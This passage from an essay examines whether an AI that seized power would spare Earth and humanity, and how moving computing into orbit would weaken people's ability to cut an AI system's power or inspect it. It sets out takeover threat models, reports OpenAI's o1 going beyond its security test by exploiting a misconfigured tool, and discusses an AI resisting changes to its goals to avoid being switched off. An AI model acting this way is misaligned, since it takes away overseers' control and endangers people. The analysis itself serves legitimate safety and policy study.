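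Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living things on a square meter of ground releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. Even if that were true of the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would release only as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, and the Sun emits that much in less than half a millisecond. An AI that already controlled the Sun's output would therefore gain almost no energy by burning life as fuel.

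Earth would be worth more to an AI that was just starting out, and any AI that people build will start on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first machines could use the oceans as coolant and turn Earth's plentiful matter into space probes. Going without these would delay the AI's spread into space, and during that delay the expansion of the universe would carry more distant galaxies out of reach.

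Soares gives another reason, unrelated to resources. People who had built one superintelligent AI could build a second, which might seriously rival the first. Soares thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them forever. Carl Shulman, who made the case for moving industry off Earth, replied in the comments that even several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with the people themselves. If he is right, fear of a rival would be a weak motive for an AI that was already secure, though it could be a strong one while the AI was still taking control.

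### What a Dyson swarm would do to Earth

An AI could also destroy life on Earth from space, by collecting sunlight before it reached the planet. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on how AI might affect animals, works through a plan that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed in *Eternity in six hours*. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. Each batch of mirrors would power the mining for the next, so the work would speed up. The project would take 31 years, but sunlight on Earth would hardly change for the first 27. Most of the dimming would come in the last two or three years, too late for people to do much about it.

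Whether Earth would freeze, as Soares and *Welfare biology and AI* both expect, depends on where the swarm's waste heat goes. If the heat spread evenly in all directions as infrared, Earth would receive about as much heat as it does now. Plants would still die in the dark, along with almost everything that depends on them. The oceans would freeze only if the swarm sent much of its energy or heat elsewhere.

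The swarm's builder could leave a gap for Earth, but would give up more by doing so than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. *Welfare biology and AI* estimates that a gap would reduce the swarm's output by about 5 parts in 10 billion if collectors moved aside whenever they came between Earth and the Sun. Leaving a permanently empty band around the swarm would reduce it by about 4 parts in 100,000.

Both estimates treat the Sun as a point, but it is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 850,000 kilometers across, and most of the light passing through would miss Earth.

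| Way of sparing Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that hits Earth | 4.5 parts in 10 billion | $77 |
| A gap that follows Earth | 14 parts in a million | $2.3 million |
| A permanently empty band | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

A second layer of collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passes through the empty band and misses Earth, so less sunlight would be lost. Keeping the band empty would also be difficult because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. Collectors could stay out of the band only by hovering, perhaps held up by the pressure of sunlight.

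Leaving a gap in the swarm for sunlight wouldn't be enough to save Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the swarm's infrared would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it away. If Earth received full sunlight plus an equal amount of infrared, it would warm by 54°C, according to the simple formula that Balbi and Lingam use for waste heat. The collectors would also have to adjust constantly to keep the gap in line with Earth, because anything closer to the Sun orbits faster than Earth does.

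Building the swarm outside Earth's orbit would avoid the shadow. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that a partial swarm at a little over twice Earth's distance from the Sun could supply 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3°C. That is hundreds of billions of times the power people use now. But the swarm would need silicon with almost twice the mass of the Moon, and a builder who wanted more power would have to find more material or accept more warming on Earth.

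Even so, an owner of the Sun who wanted to spare Earth could do it with a small share of their resources. But someone would have to design the swarm so that sunlight still reached Earth, and then maintain it. *Welfare biology and AI* points out that even a swarm built this way would gradually block Earth's light if failed collectors drifted into the gap and nobody removed them.

### Why trade might not save people

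People might hope to pay for their sunlight by working for the AI. The economic law of comparative advantage seems to support this, because it shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
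| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| With trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at both jobs.

But the law of comparative advantage only compares trading with not trading. Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land, and the law doesn't guarantee that Sylvania's workers will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay, and many went to slaughter.

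Earth intercepts about 170 petawatts of sunlight, or 21 megawatts per person. Solar cells with 22% efficiency could turn one person's share into enough electricity to run about 2,600 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. For trade alone to justify leaving Earth its sunlight, an average person would have to be worth more to the AI than those 2,600 processors. That seems very unlikely if AI can do all human work.

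One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that this leaves out the drawbacks of taking things by force. People would fight back, laws and norms would be obstacles, and other AI systems might stop trusting one that had attacked its neighbors. The matter in human bodies is worth so little that even small drawbacks could outweigh it. Other commenters replied that an AI with advanced enough technology could kill everyone before anyone resisted.

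The commenter's argument is strongest while AI systems still depend on people and on one another. It is weaker once an AI has its own factories in space. More resources there would make Earth less tempting, but they would also leave the AI with less to lose from a fight on Earth.

### Keeping what people already have

Several commenters noticed that Arnault does give money away, which weakens the comparison, since it would have been correct to guess that such a rich man would spare a little for others. One commenter put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in the example.

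Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he chooses. His $170 billion fortune would pay for only about two billion gifts of $77, and he could spend $77 on far more than two billion things. Even if he gave his money away at random, he would be unlikely to pick any particular one.

Another commenter objected that people would be asking to keep something they already have, not asking for a gift. Most people think it is worse to take someone's house than to refuse to buy them one. An AI trained on human writing might have learned the same distinction. If so, it would have a reason to spare Earth that doesn't apply to Arnault sending $77 to a stranger. There is also only one Earth to spare, whereas billions of strangers could ask Arnault for money.

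A skeptical reply was that, after many generations of AI systems, the latest might see no reason to favor humans' claims over those of all the AI systems that came in between. But humans came first and already live on Earth, so an AI that respected existing claims could still favor them.

People set aside national parks for wildlife even though the land has other uses, and AI systems might leave Earth to people in the same way. Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the solar system's planets, which is probably less than the share of Earth's land that is in national parks.

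Nature parks show that powerful beings sometimes leave room for weaker ones. But people created the parks because they like wild places, and often chose land that was not worth much for anything else. People have also wiped out many species that did them no harm. The example therefore supports the hope that AI systems will care about humans, but gives little support to the claim that a large solar system makes caring unnecessary.

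### AI systems that want very little

An AI that wanted very little might leave Earth alone even if it did not care about people. Economists usually assume local nonsatiation, which means that a person can always be made a little better off. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution, Noah Smith argues that this assumption would fail for an AI able to rewrite its own goals, because the AI could make itself perfectly content with what it had. It would then have no use for endless water, energy or land.

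Smith sees a milder version of this in people, whose spending has shifted from goods to services as they have become richer. He suggests letting fairly smart AI systems change their own goals as a possible alignment technique, so that each could turn itself into "a harmless stoner."

One gap in this argument is that an AI would judge any change to itself by the goals it already had. An AI that wanted to build as many telescopes as possible would have a reason to refuse the change, because a contented version of itself would build fewer. Smith's idea works only if the AI values its own contentment more than whatever it was built to do. Even then, it might want a lot of energy and many defenses to make sure nobody could ever switch it off.

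Yudkowsky answered the general idea of easygoing AI in the Arnault post, more than a year before Smith wrote. If an AI escaped from OpenAI into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argued, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. Companies will keep going until they have an AI that is ambitious enough to be useful, and even a thousand easygoing AIs couldn't protect Earth from it.

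Yudkowsky also thinks that training AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program, but a bug had kept the program from starting. Although nobody had asked it to repair the test, the model searched the network, found a misconfigured tool that controlled the test's software, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer.

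The example shows persistence on one task, which is much less than trying to use the whole Sun. Yudkowsky's other example is Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn although it has no emotions. He says a version that let pawns go once it was sure of winning would be harder to build. But the developers of HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, rewarded it only for winning and then struggled to make it finish off games it had already won. How hard an AI tries therefore seems to depend on what its developers reward.

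Yudkowsky has two further arguments that apply even to an AI with modest goals. An AI that prefers to put in little effort might find that the easiest plan is to build another AI that works hard. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, and more energy could always advance just one of them a little further, the AI would want all of the Sun's energy. Both arguments seem plausible, though neither has been tested on a system capable of such plans.

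If Smith is right, contented AI systems wouldn't need the resources of space any more than those of Earth. His proposal to develop space is useful mainly if some AI systems turn out not to be content.

### How little it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that a completely indifferent AI would probably kill people, but doubts that an AI would be completely indifferent. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimates that an AI could gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so an AI that cared about people even that much would let them live.

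A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100, and a billionth is about $100,000. People spend far more than that on things most of them hardly think about, such as preserving nature, helping strangers and honoring gods that few of them believe in.

For an AI, the main disadvantage of sparing humans would be delay. The fastest way to build up industry would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect, so an AI that wanted them to live would have to build more slowly. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. In the long run, the AI would lose the galaxies that moved out of reach during that time. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts that loss at about one part in five billion a year, or about one part in 60 billion a month.

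This argument depends on the size of space much more than Yudkowsky's does, because the loss is tiny only in comparison with everything an AI could eventually reach. But it doesn't require the AI to reach other galaxies. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so an AI that never left the solar system would also lose about a five-billionth of its future energy by waiting a year. It would then lose much more energy from a gap in the Dyson swarm than from the delay, but still only about 14 millionths of its energy if the gap followed Earth.

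Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, mostly for reasons other than resources. Weak AI systems might kill people to win, or threaten to kill them and then do it. Others might have a particular use for Earth, such as turning it into a data center.

Soares replied that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but that this might not help the people alive today. A person who loves nature might still want to change it a great deal to end the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI that liked some human qualities might build improved imitations of people and let the originals die. If it preferred the imitations, it would not keep people alive just because doing so took few resources.

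### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to estimate how likely these possibilities are in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt assumes that AI systems have already gone badly against their developers' intentions and seized effectively all power, so the percentages below don't include the chance of this happening.

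Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The estimate then goes in steps:

1. There is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. There is a 15% to 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough.
3. Together, these give a chance of about 70% that people survive the expansion because of such a motive.
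4. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the chance of survival to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt then adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AI systems that actively want to kill or alter people. In total, Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

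The 85% in the first step is the most debatable figure. Greenblatt attributed only about 40% of it to AI systems that care about humans themselves. The rest rests on the possibility that someone else would reward the AI for sparing people. For example, the AI might meet aliens who want humans to survive, or it might take part in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return.

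In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself at about 35%. At that figure, if trade didn't help and a slight motive failed one time in five, industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people in about 70% of takeovers. Greenblatt's estimate of 25% therefore relies heavily on trade with beings that may not exist. Greenblatt has also become somewhat more pessimistic, raising the 25% to about 35% and the 15% to about 25%.

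Yudkowsky and Soares give such arguments little weight. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page on their book's website, they accept that people might survive in some unusual scenarios but say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone. Greenblatt calls that degree of confidence implausible. All of them agree that people would lose control of the future.

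### Why shelters are cheaper than a living planet

An AI could keep people alive without sparing Earth. Greenblatt describes one that boils the oceans and destroys all natural life while people live in shelters. It could build up industry at full speed until it could make the shelters, pause to move people into them, and then continue. Most of the delay would come from gathering billions of people.

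To spare Earth, the AI would have to stop building there much earlier and build most of its industry somewhere else, such as the Moon or Mercury, starting with fewer factories. Greenblatt thinks this would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one. The table shows how many galaxies these delays would lose at Ord's rate.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
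|---|---|---|
| People in shelters | Probably under a month | Under 1 in 60 billion |
| | Very likely under a year | Under 1 in 5 billion |
| A habitable Earth | Probably under a year | Under 1 in 5 billion |
| | Under three years | Under 1 in 1.7 billion |

Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take even fewer resources. Greenblatt thinks this might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, and counts it as death if the people would not accept it on reflection.

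The chance that Earth stays habitable is lower than the 75% chance that most people survive the expansion, because sparing the planet could take ten or more times as much concern as sparing its people. The AI would also have to care about more than people's survival, since an AI satisfied with keeping people alive in shelters would have no reason to give up resources to preserve oceans and forests.

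Developing space early could narrow this gap. If factories were already running on the Moon when an AI took over, the AI could expand there with less delay and would give up less by sparing Earth. This is probably the strongest argument for Smith's proposal as a safeguard against a misaligned AI. But early development would help only if the AI cared at least slightly about Earth and was willing to wait.

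### When a short delay is expensive

Not every AI would be willing to wait. Ord's figures are for a patient AI that values a galaxy in a billion years as much as a galaxy today. An AI that valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.8% of what it cared about from a one-month delay. That is nearly 500 million times the patient AI's loss, and a slight concern for people would not be enough to make it accept the delay. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over, since a takeover also takes time, and would be more willing to make deals with people.

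Competition could make even a patient AI hurry. Suppose two AI systems are racing to build industry, and each doubles its factories every 16 days, the fastest rate in Binder's calculations. If one of them stops for a month to build shelters, it ends up about a quarter the size of the other. Even a two-day pause would leave it 8% smaller, and that difference might decide a war.

Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AI systems as a whole gain almost nothing by moving a few days faster, but one system can gain a much larger share of the resources by doing so. Each might prefer to spare Earth and still destroy it, because the first to slow down could lose much of its share to the others.

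The size of space gives Earth little protection in such a race. The asteroids might hold far more metal than Earth, but an AI that had to win this month would use whatever it could reach in that time. Until there was a large industrial base in space, most of that would be on Earth.

The AI systems could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together. Greenblatt expects slight concern for people to fail to protect them only if the systems can't coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial share of any one system's resources. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead quickly. That would remove the pressure of a race, but the outcome would then depend on that AI's goals.

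An AI might also care slightly about people but never get around to helping them. Large organizations often neglect tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even when pursuing them would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely, because an AI that could take apart planets should be better than such organizations at keeping track of small tasks.

### Whether slight concern buys a slight share

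A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something is different from spending a small share of your resources on it. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

Sparing Earth could delay an AI's expansion into space. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, a one-year delay would mean losing about four of them, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. An AI that liked having humans around would still sacrifice Earth if it preferred to have those four galaxies.

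Greenblatt replied that the concern he has in mind is a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that fraction turns out to be. He thinks this concern is natural because many people have it. Few people, even among those who try to do the most good overall, would kill everyone on a planet to gain an extra galaxy, and most would leave an alien civilization alone if that meant giving up a tiny part of what they owned. People with this attitude don't weigh the lives of those who already exist against every other use of the same matter.

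The objector agreed that this describes many people but doubted that it would describe an AI trained by reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought that ignoring the absolute size of a loss would be a serious handicap for an advanced AI. Greenblatt argued only that an AI might have preferences about more than the final arrangement of matter in the universe, and that nobody can yet rule this out.

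The behavior of current AI systems can't settle whether systems with the resources of space would leave Earth alone, because none has had to choose between people and resources on that scale. Current systems have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, which is some reason to expect them to share human attitudes toward promises, property and killing. But further training changes their behavior in ways developers don't fully understand, and a system able to redesign itself might not keep those attitudes.

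Whether a larger universe makes Earth safer depends on which kind of concern an AI has. If the AI is willing to give up a fixed share of its resources, Earth is safer in a larger universe because a habitable planet is a smaller part of the total. But Earth is in more danger if the AI weighs it against the galaxies it would lose, since each year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach in a larger universe.

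## How leaving Earth changes human control over computing

As long as AI systems depend on people for power, chips and rockets, people can withhold those supplies and so don't have to rely on the systems' goodwill. Moving computing into space would change which supplies people can withhold and who can withhold them.

### Two readings of separation

One reader of Forethought's report on orbital data centers thought that moving data centers, mining and production into space would be a clear gain for AI safety, because AI systems would no longer share the only planet where people can live. The reader admitted that this would be very hard, but people might be able to show AI systems that they would lose less by leaving than by risking an uncertain conflict on Earth, and the systems might not mind if the move took a thousand years.

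This argument works best for moderately powerful AI systems. A weaker system couldn't leave Earth without human help, and a much stronger one might win a conflict so easily that it had no reason to avoid it.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney takes the opposite view in *Dark Skies* (2020), arguing that expansion into space makes human survival less likely. The engineer Kenneth Roy summarizes Deudney's main reasons in a review for the website Centauri Dreams. Weapons in orbit could strike any point on Earth within minutes, so a nation with unchallenged control of orbit could dictate to the others. Anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. If AI systems ran the industry in space, they would have both advantages over people on Earth.

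Roy thinks Deudney overstates the danger, since countries can already deliver nuclear weapons without going through space. He also suggests that distance could make dangerous research safer, because people could do it at isolated stations and destroy any station where something went wrong. This would work better for a dangerous machine than for a dangerous AI model, which could leave over the data link that an orbital data center needs to be useful.

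### Where people can refuse a data center on the ground

A data center developer on Earth usually needs a building permit from a city or county, a grid connection from a utility, and often a supply of cooling water. Each of these requirements gives people a chance to refuse the project or ask for something in return, such as tax revenue or a new power line at the developer's expense. Residents can also vote out officials who approve too many projects.

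They often use this power. Forethought cites an estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed American projects worth more than $98 billion by mid-2025. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. In the second quarter the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

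These totals are large, though they include delayed projects, which may still open later or in another county. At $35 to 60 billion per gigawatt, the first-quarter projects would come to roughly two to four gigawatts. The average draw of all the world's data centers grew by about eight gigawatts in all of 2025.

Opponents have also moved from fighting single projects to seeking general rules. Legislators filed more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. By September, New York had announced a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers and Cleveland had paused new standalone ones (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Forethought still thinks that permits don't limit the industry as a whole but are becoming more of a problem.

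### What remains after launch

| What the operator needs | Who can refuse it on the ground | Who can refuse it in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Site and building permit | City or county | Nobody for the satellites; local authorities for factories and launch sites |
| Electricity | Utility and its regulators | Nobody |
| Cooling water | Local water supplier | Nobody |
| Launch license | Not needed | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for American launches |
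| Radio spectrum | Rarely needed | FCC, and regulators in other countries with ground stations |
| Chips | Chip makers and governments that control exports | The same |
| Customers | Governments where the customers live | The same |

Moving computing into orbit removes most local control over it but not national control. The operator would pay no property tax on a satellite, but governments could still tax the operator's profits. Forethought points out that an operator can get approval for a whole system once and then keep launching, whereas a developer on the ground needs new approval for each site.

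National governments could be as strict as any town. The FAA limits Starship to 145 launches a year. At that rate, SpaceX would need four to seven years to launch as much computing as Americans blocked or delayed on the ground in one quarter, assuming the satellites in Forethought's slower scenario, or one or two years with satellites as light as Musk hopes for.

Forethought estimates that the launch limit would have to rise at least 35-fold, to more than 5,000 a year, for orbital computing to become a substantial share of total computing. It thinks the government will probably not block the increase. Two executive orders in 2025 directed agencies to drop or speed up environmental reviews of launches. But a later administration could reverse them, and thousands of launches a year might provoke new opposition.

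The remaining controls also take effect slowly. A utility can cut off a data center in seconds, but if a government stopped all launches, the satellites already in orbit would keep running. At Forethought's assumed failure rate of 9% a year, about half the chips would still work after seven years, though other parts might wear out sooner.

To act faster, a government would have to order the company to switch its satellites off. This works as long as the satellites are controlled by the company's staff, who live under the government's laws. Closing the country's ground stations might not be enough, since lasers between satellites could carry the data to a station elsewhere.

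Short satellite lifetimes keep the operator dependent on Earth. A company that has to replace a fifth of its satellites every year can't go long without a launch license. It would depend on Earth much less if factories in space made most of the satellites, though it would probably still need chips from the ground.

### Who answers for a satellite

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 100 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Three of its articles matter most for orbital computing:

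- Article II forbids countries to claim territory in space, whether by using it, occupying it or any other means.
- Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorize and continually supervise them.
- Article VIII gives the country that registers a satellite jurisdiction and control over it.

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no government owns an orbit, so none can charge a data center rent there as a landowner could. Under Article VIII, an American satellite stays under American law while it passes over France. French inspectors would have no right to seize it, but France could refuse permission for a ground station and regulate what the satellite's operator sells to French customers.

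A country harmed by a satellite takes its claim to the country that launched it. Under a 1972 convention, the launching country must pay for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong, but it pays for damage to another satellite only if it was at fault. These rules have rarely been tested. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. If satellites from several countries damaged the ozone layer, it would be much harder to trace the damage to each country and bill for it.

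Forethought warns that AI developers might exploit uncertainty over which country's rules apply in space. A company could try to register its satellites in a country with lax rules, as many shipowners do. It would still be subject to American control while it used American rockets, because the FAA also reviews their payloads.

The Outer Space Treaty is based on the expectation that a government will be responsible for every satellite. If an AI system seized control of American satellites, the United States would still be legally responsible for them, but the treaty would give other countries no way to stop the AI.

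Even without an AI takeover, it's unclear who in the American government should supervise orbital computing. The legal news site Mondaq notes that orbital data centers raise questions about how far the FCC's authority extends beyond radio. An executive order directed the Department of Commerce to evaluate ways to regulate new kinds of space activity, and Congress has spent nearly a decade trying to pass a comprehensive law on commercial space.

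### The permit for a million satellites

The FCC's approval of SpaceX's Starmind satellites in November shows that agencies can leave some effects of a project unreviewed. SpaceX's application described the system as a first step toward a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power, according to the FCC's February notice. The FCC, whose main job in space is to allocate radio frequencies, found that the plan "serves the public interest" and meets its debris rules, but it dismissed environmental concerns as outside its authority, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).

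The American Astronomical Society, the satellite company Viasat and Amazon's satellite business all asked the FCC to reject Elon Musk's plan for one million orbital data centers. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Marcia Smith, 2026) reports that the astronomers argue the FCC should consider harm to their work because no other licensing agency can.

The approval stands for now, but opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to overturn it (Pultarova, 2026, *Pollution and collision risks*). Because agency staff issued the approval, opponents can ask the agency's commissioners to review it before going to court.

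Opponents are likely to argue that the FCC should have studied the environmental effects before approving the satellites. Grossman (2026) reports in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* that the environmental law group Earthjustice has accused the agency of failing to consider them. SpaceX denies that the National Environmental Policy Act covers the decision. That question was already in dispute in March, when Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026) filed comments on it in *NEPA and SpaceX Orbital Data Centers*.

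The FCC has sometimes held SpaceX back. In January, the FCC (2026) put off a decision on second-generation Starlink satellites beyond the first 15,000. But in July it adopted rules under which it presumes that applications are acceptable if they meet certain criteria, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Later applications may therefore get less scrutiny, although the rules also require operators to share tracking data, which should help prevent collisions.

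### Hard to enter, easy to destroy

Forethought concludes that data in orbit would be harder to steal but the computers would be easier to destroy. A thief can't walk up to a satellite, and it has no on-site technicians to bribe. RAND has defined five levels of security for an AI model's parameters, and no existing data center reaches the highest, which should withstand the most capable governments. Orbit would remove some of the threats that are hardest to defend against. Ground equipment would still be exposed, as it was in 2022, when hackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe.

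Isolation in orbit would protect computers from theft, but it would also make them hard to inspect. A government that wanted to know which model a company was training could send people to a building on the ground, but for a satellite it would have to trust data from the operator. Outsiders could estimate how much computing was in orbit by counting the satellites and measuring their solar panels. That could help countries check whether operators were following a limit on computing, but it would reveal little about what the computers were doing.

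Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars. Under its cost model, a 150-kilowatt satellite would cost about $5 million if launches cost $100 per kilogram. At $20 million a shot, an attacker would spend more than $130 billion to destroy a gigawatt of separate satellites that cost $35 billion to build and launch. A single five-gigawatt station would be a far better target, since a few hits could disable hardware worth about $175 billion.

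Debris makes such attacks dangerous for everyone, including the attacker. But a country with few satellites has less to lose, and Forethought worries that such a country could threaten to fill a whole band of orbits with debris. In 2022 the United States promised to stop testing missiles that destroy satellites, but negotiations on limiting these weapons have mostly stalled.

Jamming does less lasting damage. Iran's jamming of Starlink in 2026 pushed data losses above 80%, but SpaceX reduced them to about 10% in some areas. Microwave weapons might also disable satellites without creating debris, but an attacker would need a great many to stop a large fleet.

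Shooting down a dangerous AI system's satellites is a poor substitute for cutting its power. If the system controlled a million satellites and ignored commands, the debris from destroying them could ruin orbits that people rely on. Jamming could cut the satellites off from Earth, but they would keep running and could still communicate with one another by laser. The system might also have copies of itself on the ground.

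### Dependence on one launch company

Forethought estimates that the closest rivals to SpaceX's Starship are three to five years behind. SpaceX also owns an AI laboratory, so another laboratory that wanted computing in orbit would have to buy launches from a competitor, which could charge it more or make it wait. Chinese companies have their own rockets, but none as large.

Musk already controls two thirds of all active satellites, according to *The Independent*, which Grossman quotes. If SpaceX added a million and nobody else launched any, his share would exceed 99%.

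A government might find it easier to regulate one launch company than hundreds of developers on the ground, provided it was willing to refuse that company something. Refusing SpaceX is harder for the United States because it depends on the company for services such as Starshield, the military version of Starlink. One remedy would be to require SpaceX to launch rivals' satellites on the same terms as its own, just as some countries require companies that own railway tracks to give rival train operators equal terms.

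The FCC sets deadlines partly so that companies don't hold frequencies that others could use. But Starmind's first deadline isn't until November 2033, so the deadlines will do little to protect rivals before then.

The importance of this concentration depends on how much computing moves. The orbital share will probably be small at first, but Forethought thinks SpaceX could use its head start to build an advantage that would last even after others had comparable rockets.

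### Reserving Earth by law

Governments could go further than licensing and reserve Earth for living things, sending heavy computing off the planet. Any country can restrict data centers on its own land, but if only one did, developers would mostly build in other countries. A worldwide rule would need a treaty.

A treaty restricting computing on Earth would have a precedent in Antarctica, where a protocol has banned mining since 1998. But few companies wanted to mine under the ice, whereas Earth is now the cheapest place to run computers, so a country that obeyed the computing treaty could fall behind one that cheated.

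Controlling chips would make it more realistic to enforce restrictions on computing on Earth. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the governments that oversee them could deny chips to anyone who broke the rules. Large data centers are also hard to hide because they use hundreds of megawatts of power and release it as heat. But until rockets could carry far more, a strict ban would mainly limit how much AI people could use. A more practical rule would cap computing power on Earth and lower the cap as launch capacity grew. The rule would also have to cover heavy industry to stop an automated economy from overheating the planet.

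It would be harder to promise AI systems space in exchange for Earth. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prevents any government from giving them territory there. Since 2015, American law has allowed companies to own what they mine in space, but not the ground they mine it from. Countries without rockets might also object to handing over the rest of the solar system.

Policing such a deal would be even harder far from Earth. Roy asks whether one world government could control thousands of settlements spread across the solar system, and how anyone would stop a single person who controlled an asteroid from aiming it at Earth. An AI system that controlled an asteroid would pose the same problem.

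A law works on those who fear punishment or want to obey it. An AI system stronger than every government would have no punishment to fear, so a law protecting Earth would work only if the system wanted to obey it.

Moving into space could itself create that imbalance. Suppose AI systems promise to leave Earth alone if people help them build factories on the Moon. As long as the factories need chips from Earth, people can punish a broken promise by cutting off the supply. Once the factories make their own chips, people lose that leverage. Economists call this a commitment problem, because people would have to give up their leverage before knowing whether the AI systems would keep their promise.

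People could delay that moment by keeping chip production on Earth, but its demand for power and water would stay on Earth too. Competing AI systems might enforce the boundary against one another, since one that seized Earth's resources could threaten the rest. But they might equally agree to divide Earth among themselves.

The law would have more effect while people and companies still controlled the AI systems. If the law had moved much of the world's industry to the Moon, an AI system that took over later would give up less by sparing Earth.
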